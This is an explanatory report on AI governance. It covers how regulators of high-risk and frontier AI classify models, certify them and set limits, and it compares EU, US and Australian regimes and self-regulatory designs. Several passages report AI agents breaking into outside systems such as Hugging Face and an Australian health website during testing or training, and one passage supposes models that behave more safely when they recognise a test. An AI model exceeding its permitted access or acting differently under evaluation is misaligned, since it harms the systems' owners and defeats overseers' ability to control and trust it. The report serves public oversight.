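# How a regulator of high-risk AI classifies systems, certifies them and sets quantitative limits

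## What a regulator of high-risk AI has to decide

A regulator of high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) is a public body with legal authority over AI that could do serious harm. The European Union has one in its AI Office, New York State has just formed another, and Australia's government has announced plans for a third. Such a regulator has three technical functions, which it shares with the older regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices. Classification assigns a system, model or company to a legal risk class, which determines the duties that apply. Certification is a formal finding, by the regulator or a body it approves, that a product or company meets a stated standard. The third function is setting quantitative limits. Some are risk limits, which state the greatest probability of a given harm that the regulator will accept. Others are triggers, which are values of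 a measurable quantity, such as a company's revenue, above which duties begin.

### How the three functions connect

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text and can answer questions on nearly anything. The law puts a model in the upper of two classes if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This one took 1.2 × 10^26, so it is in the upper class, and the company may not release it without a certificate. Before issuing one, a certifier must conclude that the model adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. The certifier can be any body outside the developer that makes such findings.

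Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the regulator uses a test instead. The certifier sends the model 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, and the model must refuse at least 999. The regulator derived this pass mark from the limit by assuming that about 100 people a year will ask for such help, and that one useful answer in 10,000 leads to an attack. Multiplying 100 by 1/1,000 by 1/10,000 gives 1 in 100,000, which is the limit.

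An error in one part of this process can undermine the rest. If the company counts only its main training run, at 0.8 × 10^26, and leaves out a later round of 0.4 × 10^26, the model drops into the lower class, where no certifier examines it and the limit does not apply. If the class is right but 1,000 people a year ask for help instead of the expected 100, the model passes the same test and the certifier has made no mistake, but the real risk is ten times the limit. The certifier can also make a mistake, for instance by testing the model as a chatbot when the company means to sell it with access to the web and to customers' bank accounts. Lax certification can in turn affect classification, because after two years of clean certificates the regulator may decide that its trigger is too low and raise it.

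The regulator's three functions depend on one another, so the model in the example meets an effective barrier only if the class, the test and the certifier are all right. If each step fails 10% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and more than a quarter of dangerous models would get through. If each step worked as a backup for the others, only one in 1,000 would. The dependence also affects harmless models, because one put in the upper class by mistake has to wait for a certificate it doesn't need.

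A bill now before the US Congress shows how easily a law's wording can miss the case that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the shutdown power might well not apply to it.

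### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act, which sets common AI rules for the Union, applies the term "high-risk" to uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, which can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include using software to score exams, sort job applications, decide who gets a loan, or serve as a safety component of a surgical robot or a transport network. The two lower levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk. The harm from a high-risk use often falls on one person at a time, but the total can be large when the same software judges many people.

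Most of the recent American laws and bills use the idea differently. They address models that could contribute to mass-casualty or loss-of-control events, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting in ways the developer can no longer stop. The danger comes from what the model can do, whatever its owner intends it for. These rules apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. The AI Act also covers these models, under separate rules and the term "systemic risk".

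Neither group contains the other. A program that sorts job applications can be small and cheap and still be high-risk in the EU's sense. A frontier model that a publisher uses to edit prose is not in a high-risk use, though the same model might be able to plan a cyberattack. For a regulator, the practical difference is the evidence available. A bank's scoring software makes thousands of decisions, so an inspector can count its mistakes. Mass-casualty events are too rare for that, so any limit on them has to rest on inference.

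Rules on high-risk uses apply mostly to the AI system and the setting in which people use it, while rules on frontier AI apply to the model and the company that trained it. A model is the trained program, in essence a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with everything around it, including the interface, the tools it can operate and the safeguards. The developer (the AI Act's word is "provider") trains the model or builds the system, and the deployer puts the system to use. If a hospital buys software for sorting emergency patients, the hospital is the deployer and the firm that sold the software is the system's developer. A third company may have developed the underlying model.

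Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legislators often use it as a trigger for frontier rules because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before anyone has tested the model. It is still only a loose guide to danger. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act (the main federal bill) and a Utah bill that failed this year both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

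### Why some decisions come before release

Ordinary law deals with much harm after it has happened, through liability. A court orders a company to pay the people it has hurt, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care. This requires no risk classes or certifiers, and it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, who usually knows the model best. Liability may be enough for many harms, and some American legislators want to extend it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

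Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that removes the risk for $500 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the company would lose money by paying for it. Money is also a poor remedy when the harm includes deaths.

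Liability also depends on somebody finding out what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website during training. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. High-risk uses have the same problem. The European Commission gives the example that if nobody can find out why a system reached its decision about a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether the system treated the applicant unfairly.

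Advance checks are only as good as the regulator's knowledge of what makes a model dangerous, which is still limited, and they delay harmless products along with dangerous ones. They can also come too late if they are required only at release. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both came from models still inside the company, before any release decision, so a certificate required at release would not have come in time for either. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Crowell & Moring note that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its deployment, on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk."

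### Who holds the functions in December 2026

| Regime | Who classifies | Who certifies or checks | Who sets limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | The AI Act by rule; the Commission can also designate single models | Outside experts test the most capable models | The Act sets triggers; developers set their own risk limits | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
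| California: SB 53, SB 813, AB 1405 | Statute | Private auditors, under a new validation process | Developers, in their safety frameworks | SB 53 in force since January 2026; auditor laws date from October 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, DIGIT | Statute, by revenue | DIGIT and a state research centre review safety frameworks | Developers, in their safety frameworks | In force from 1 January 2027 |
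| Illinois: SB 315 | Statute | Independent auditors | Developers, in their safety frameworks | In force from the start of 2027 |
| Australia: planned regulator | Undecided | AI Safety Institute would assess models | Undecided | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law |
| US federal: White House Accord | Nobody; six companies signed | An external auditor | The signatories, who plan to agree on standards | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |
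| US federal: Super Intelligence Force | Nobody; advice only | Nobody | Nobody; its report will cover standards | Report due about 1 February 2027 |
| US federal: FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The bill, by compute and research spending | Independent auditors | The bill sets triggers; the Commerce Secretary judges emergencies | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 |

None of these regimes requires an outside certificate before a frontier model is released, and none sets a risk limit as a probability. Developers wrote most of the existing limits themselves, in safety frameworks, the documents they publish on how they assess and limit severe risks. The EU does require a check, called a conformity assessment, before sale for high-risk uses. The full sequence of classification, certification and quantitative limits is still hypothetical for frontier models.

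The EU has gone furthest towards enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. So far it has sent questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. The Act's exemption for research activities makes this harder because the breaches happened in testing, but the same sources think the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment instead.

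Three American states have overlapping but different rules, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state by 1 January. A new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), will oversee them, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois imposes similar duties and also requires audits. In October California also enacted laws that create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California's measures in this field are SB 813, on private verifiers, and AB 1405, on auditors.

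Australia plans to require companies to secure their models, manage serious risks, admit independent evaluators, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has named neither a start date nor the thresholds that would bring a company or model within the rules. Without those thresholds, a regulator cannot yet determine which companies and models are covered. The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the head of the country's computing society asking where the qualified people will come from.

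Nothing at the US federal level binds a developer to any of this. The six signatories of the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the accord as supporting legislation only "over time".

The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to advise the president. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the count starts on 4 October, the date MeriTalk gives for the group's creation, or mid-February if it starts on 16 October, when *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the start of its work. The group is considering compulsory incident reports. According to the Hindustan Times,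 its charter also calls for a view on standards for advanced models and on the dangers of too much regulation.

That leaves the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew from a broader June draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Act's main duties, which grow with the size of the developer: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. As introduced, the Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the New York and Illinois laws.

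The bill can still pass in this Congress if both chambers approve it before 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses, but that looks unlikely. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte told reporters in November that he still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the deadline, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws survive, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), relays a report that she may go ahead without him. She has little reason to hurry because her party takes over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56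 in the Senate. A new bill would still need the signature of a president who prefers the voluntary approach.

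## Choosing the kind of body and dividing its work

A legislature must decide what kind of body should hold these three functions before it assigns them. Current proposals use four forms. In the first, a government agency issues the licences that companies need to release models, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. In the second, a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which is an industry body, writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. In the third, an agency licenses private certifiers, which compete for developers' business. In the fourth, an international body certifies countries' regulatory systems, and each country's own regulator oversees the companies.

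| Question | Licensing agency | Supervised SRO | Competing private certifiers | International certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The agency, within its statute | The SRO, with its supervisor's approval | The agency sets the standard; certifiers may design the tests | Member states |
| Who tests? | Agency staff, or experts it appoints | SRO staff | The certifier a developer hires | National regulators test companies; the international body audits the regulators |
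| Who decides? | The agency | SRO staff, then its board | The certifier | The international body on countries; national regulators on companies |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The industry | Developers, as customers | Member states |
| Who can overrule? | Courts, and politicians if the agency isn't independent | The supervisor, then courts | The licensing agency, then courts | Member states, which can ignore a finding |

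A regulatory arrangement is most open to pressure when one party has several roles in it. For example, a developer that chooses and pays its certifier has two ways to push for a lenient result.

### The EU AI Office as a working agency

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a licensing agency for frontier AI now in operation, although it issues no licences. It is a department of the European Commission, a political body that takes the formal decisions on fines and restrictions. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, but need not wait for approval. The EU budget funds the office, and developers can appeal to the EU's courts.

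*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot plan a serious cyberattack. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can ask for the test results behind the claim. If those are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to test the model itself or the Commission to appoint outside experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. The developer may avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A company that ignores a request for information or refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules, according to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*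 (ai-act-law.eu).

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every kind of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would otherwise show the company what the testers were looking for.

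In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage. This is close to a licensing agency's power to refuse, but licensing keeps an unexamined model off the market by default, while the EU's rules let it go on sale unless the Commission notices the danger and acts in time.

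The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is the Act's abbreviation for general-purpose AI). Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* is too late.

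The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The office wrote to them after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

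A slow start is normal for the Commission. As Christoph notes, it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. But the platform team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

The AI Office's weakness is its small staff. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, though the two unit figures may not count the same posts. Both are far below the 160 supervisors of general-purpose models that the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends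 by 2030. Meanwhile, the EU has given the office more work, including sole supervision of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

Senior experts were especially hard to find. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit had no head for its first 18 months. The office also had no lead scientific adviser until 2026, when it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of verification and control.

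Outside experts fill part of the gap. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 members on renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is a ground for testing a model. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. When the Commission appoints an expert to test a model, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. The rule is sensible but probably makes qualified experts harder to appoint, since people often learn how frontier models work by working with the companies that make them.

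### The FINRA model and the proposals of 2026

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can address the shortage of experts differently, by paying private-sector salaries and drawing on the industry's own engineers. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

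Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June under the name FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a "Frontier AI Standards Body" along similar lines. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy summarize the proposal in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

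Within days, Bloomberg reported a similar plan inside the government. According to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal.

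The companies had a practical reason to want a standing regulator. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its newest models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the episode a de facto licensing scheme. It lacked the published standards and fixed procedures of a real one.

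It is unclear whether the Bessent plan has advanced since July. In mid-September Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI, and warned that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture". Yeni Safak's report on the hearing, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, does not mention a FINRA-style body. Two weeks after the hearing, six companies signed the White House Accord, which sets up no common regulator. Hassabis had told Axios he wanted his body operating before the end of 2026, but nothing public suggests that it will be.

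### How an AI self-regulatory organization could work

Thomas's design, the most detailed of these proposals, would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP. The government supervisor would control this threshold, because members would be tempted to move it in their own favour. The supervisor could also designate a company that had plainly arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. Companies that deploy open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would answer directly to the supervisor.

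Members would elect the industry's representatives on the board, so that no company could count on a seat. Thomas expects elected representatives to be less able to push through rules that burden only a rival. Elections help only if there are more members than seats. Only a handful of models now pass 10^26 FLOP, and Thomas accepts that each founding company may need its own seat at first, with elections starting once membership has grown.

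A majority of the board would be independent of the industry. Thomas says FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he recommends a similar margin of two or three. A margin of three would make it harder for the industry to block rules. On a board split 12 to 10, a united industry group needs one independent vote to force a tie and block a rule, and two to pass one of its own. On a board split 13 to 10, it needs two independent votes to block a rule.

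The independence of those governors therefore matters as much as their number. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift" at FINRA, where public governors' interests can shift over time. Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the independent ones. He wants governors the companies will respect, but the rule would also let the industry reject anyone it expects to be strict.

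The supervisor approves the SRO's budget and every rule it writes, and can veto a newly elected governor. It can also ask for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's answer is inadequate. Thomas combines two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. He thinks the threat of an imposed rule is necessary because an SRO left alone would stop after writing one set of rules that satisfied the statute.

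SRO staff would examine a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only for internal use, which would close part of the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. A developer that disputed a finding would first go through a settlement process. If that failed, it could appeal a formal decision against it to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly, but would probably keep its limited staff for the worst cases.

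Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power. The companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so the levy would also reach foreign models running on American computers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. If providers sold $200 billion of computing a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million. That would pay for 100 such engineers and leave half the money for computers and other staff.

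A levy also gives each developer less leverage than a membership fee would, because the sellers of computing pay it. Some leverage remains, since some of the largest sellers, including Google, also develop frontier models. The statute would have to count the computing a company uses itself, or a developer with its own data centres could avoid much of the levy.

Critics of the model object to how much authority it gives the industry. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. ARI wants government to have the final say on standards. Thomas agrees with both in principle, since the supervisor in his model can reject or replace any rule. They disagree about whether a supervisor with few experts of its own could tell when to do so.

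### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

A Supreme Court case has made it harder to choose a supervisor in the United States. Congress long protected some regulators by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for serious failings such as neglect of duty, and the Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any such failing, and she sued. Thomas interprets the outcome of *Trump v. Slaughter* as now allowing a president to remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

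If so, a new "independent" AI commission would be no better protected than an ordinary government department, so legislators can choose a supervisor for its expertise alone. Thomas finds fault with every candidate. The SEC can supervise SROs but cannot test a model for biological or cyber threats and lacks the facilities for secret work. A new agency could take years to set up. He prefers to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and to separate its testing work from the standards institute that houses it.

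In Thomas's design, the SRO's board provides the independence that the supervisor has lost. Because the SRO is a private body, the president could not dismiss its governors. Only the board could remove them, and they would serve staggered terms of more than four years. This protection is partial, because a president who wanted weak rules could have the supervisor reject every strict one, and a president with a grudge against a company could have the supervisor pursue it directly. Thomas would therefore require the supervisor to give reasons, invite public comment and defend its decisions in court. Courts also limit how much public power a private body can hold, so the design cannot simply free the board from the supervisor's control.

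The EU AI Office has no formal independence either, because it is part of the Commission. A government that threatened trade measures over a fine would be pressuring the institution that both decides the fine and negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

### Competing private certifiers

Under the third form, an agency sets the standard and private certifiers decide whether developers meet it. Several American proposals call these certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency licenses them and can revoke a licence if the certifier's work is poor. Like an SRO, they can pay market salaries. Competition gives them a reason to develop faster and cheaper tests. A government with few engineers can use the certifiers' engineers.

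Competition among certifiers can reward leniency, especially when customers are scarce. With six frontier developers and three certifiers, each certifier has two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. With 60 developers, the loss would be 5%. Nguyen and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies as the closest comparison. Firms that issued securities paid for their own ratings, which undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

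ARI adds that a market for independent assurance does not yet exist. It wants government to do the checking at first and gradually hand the work over to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. Government would keep the power to step in if the firms failed. Officials who have tested models themselves will also be better at spotting a bad certificate, but the agency will benefit from this only if it keeps some of them after the handover.

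### Separating the rules, the tools and the testing

Whatever its form, a single body need not do all the technical work. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide it into specifications, infrastructure and evaluation, each funded differently. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. In the earlier example of a model that had to refuse at least 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests, the specification is the pass mark and the definition of a refusal. Infrastructure is the shared software and equipment for running the tests. Evaluation is running them on a particular model and judging the result.

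AI companies would fund the infrastructure but not the specifications, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already builds shared tests. The authors argue that common tools make results from different evaluators comparable, and that a company gains little by paying for a tool if it cannot choose the pass mark. For the evaluations, they suggest pairing an institution accustomed to secret research, such as RAND, with a civil-rights group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The two would coordinate existing evaluators in government, universities and non-profits.

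Developers now decide release by release who may test their models and on what terms, so an evaluator that annoys a company risks losing both its income and its access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access into the same multi-year agreement, covering both internal and released models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

The division has a drawback that they do not discuss. Suppose evaluators discover that a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test. They cannot fix the test alone, because one body has to decide what a valid test looks like and another has to build it. If each of those steps takes three weeks, and the evaluators need three more to run the new test, the whole process takes nine weeks, while Google's plan allows 30 days. Every extra body with access to unreleased models also gives spies another target, and after a failure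 each body can blame the others.

Deadlines would reduce the delay, as would a joint technical team if one named body were responsible for the final finding. A simpler option is to separate teams inside one organization. Thomas would keep the staff who design tests apart from those who enforce the rules. The AI Office has several units, which between them prepare guidance, develop evaluation methods and investigate developers. Separating teams is probably enough for a publicly funded agency, since the main reason to split the work into separate bodies is to stop companies' money from influencing the pass mark. In an SRO or a market of private certifiers, full separation is more likely to be worth the delay.

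### Certifying countries

National regulators can reach only companies that sell or operate in their own territory, but a dangerous model can cause damage in other countries too. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's rules and regulator met an agreed minimum standard, and would leave that regulator to supervise companies. Members would enforce the standard by banning imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

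Aviation already works partly in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits national aviation authorities rather than licensing airlines. The US government checks foreign authorities against that organization's standards. In May 2021 the US downgraded Mexico, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States, however safe each one was. That gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator at home.

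The arrangement suits secret technology, because an international auditor can examine a regulator's procedures without seeing a model's weights, and it needs few staff. But it depends on competent national regulators, and the United States has no binding federal rules for an auditor to examine. The trade penalty is a second weakness, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and a country that shut out AI from either would seriously harm itself. Mexico, by contrast, needed the American market far more than American travellers needed Mexican airlines.

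Google's white paper describes a lighter version, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. Thomas endorses this idea. It requires trust, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept the findings of an industry-funded American body, so they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

### Matching the form to the conditions

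Most proposals understate how much the number of developers affects the choice of body. Suppose a review takes five people one month. Six developers that each release four models a year create 120 person-months of work annually, which ten full-time staff can do. With 100 developers releasing models at the same rate, the reviews would require about 167 staff. A government agency can therefore review every frontier model while the field is small, provided it can hire ten people who are good enough.

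The need for secrecy also favors a government agency. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but that tests of frontier models quickly will. An agency can give its staff security clearances and keep dangerous findings inside government. Private bodies can get clearances too, but each one that does is another place where secrets can leak.

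The United States currently has few developers and the findings are sensitive, which favours a public agency built around CAISI. The main obstacle is pay. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency every advantage of an SRO, including industry funding and exemption from civil-service salaries, but notes that it never has. If Congress still won't, a supervised SRO is the better choice. Before Congress acts, the president could start a voluntary SRO by sponsoring an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act.

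| Form | Expertise in government | Urgency | Secrecy | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Needs the most, including people who can test models | Quick if an existing agency gets the powers; slow if new | Strongest, since findings stay inside government | Best with few; the workload grows with every model |
| Supervised SRO | Needs enough to judge the SRO's rules and replace bad ones | A voluntary body can start early; binding rules need a statute | Workable if staff get clearances and foreign firms stay outside | Needs enough members that no company dominates |
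| Competing private certifiers | Needs enough to detect a lax certifier | Slow, because the market has yet to form | Weakest, since several private bodies hold access | Best with many, so that certifiers can afford to lose a client |
| International certification of countries | Needs a competent regulator in every member country | Slowest, because governments must first agree on a standard | Strong, since auditors need not see the models | Matters little; the number and power of the countries matter more |

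## Sorting systems, models and companies into risk classes

Any new regulator first has to decide which AI belongs in which risk class. It must choose whether to classify uses, models or companies, and how. It must also decide who makes the first classification, how a company can dispute it, and when to review it.

### Uses, models or companies

A law can classify AI by its use, such as scoring loan applications, and attach duties to each use. Developers can then experiment freely, and the regulator judges harm in a setting it already knows. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this approach works badly for frontier AI. A tendency to deceive people, for example, would arise while the developer trains the model, and the bank or hospital that later uses the model could neither detect nor fix it.

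Rules on uses can also reach very many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It covered any AI decision that materially affected someone's access to a job or service, and defined "decision" broadly. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

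Another objection comes from a theoretical model by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author, who describes it in Fast Company Middle East. In the model, a developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI for a particular market each choose how much to invest in safety. Weak rules that bind only the second company can backfire, because the developer may change its own investment in response. The model does not measure the effect of any actual law.

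When a regulator classifies models, the duties fall on the companies that train them, usually once training compute passes a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach was already failing in 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Training o1-mini almost certainly took less compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

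If dangerous behaviour itself triggered new legal duties, developers could most easily avoid those duties by not looking for such behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would classify the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research into broadly capable AI, or plans to in the current one. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. It might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to vet the staff who run its safety systems. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable agent with no knowledge of biology and the other is a weaker model with too much of that knowledge.

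One argument for regulating frontier developers as companies rests on a comparison between banks and drug makers. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American law regulates banks largely as companies. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so the law can assess each drug separately. Frontier developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release. Company budgets also change more slowly than the technology, and legislators can follow them without engineering knowledge.

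Research spending is a better trigger than the revenue trigger New York uses. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research and sells nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending condition but not New York's $500 million revenue threshold.

### A small developer with a dangerous model

The company trigger can miss a small firm that modifies a powerful model. A firm of 40 people could download the weights of a frontier model, remove the safeguards and train it further on virology data, all for $5 million. That is 0.5% of the sample trigger, so the firm would have no duties even if its model were the most dangerous on the market. A compute trigger might cover the firm if the law counted the operations used to train the original model.

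One reply is that the original developer probably spends more than $1 billion, and the law could require it to consider, before releasing its weights, what others might do with them. This is a good reply for developers the regulator can reach, but not for a foreign company that ignores the regulator. Falling costs also weaken the reply. If the cost of training a model with a given level of ability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $31 million in 2031. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that company triggers should be the only kind, and they leave specialized AI systems aside.

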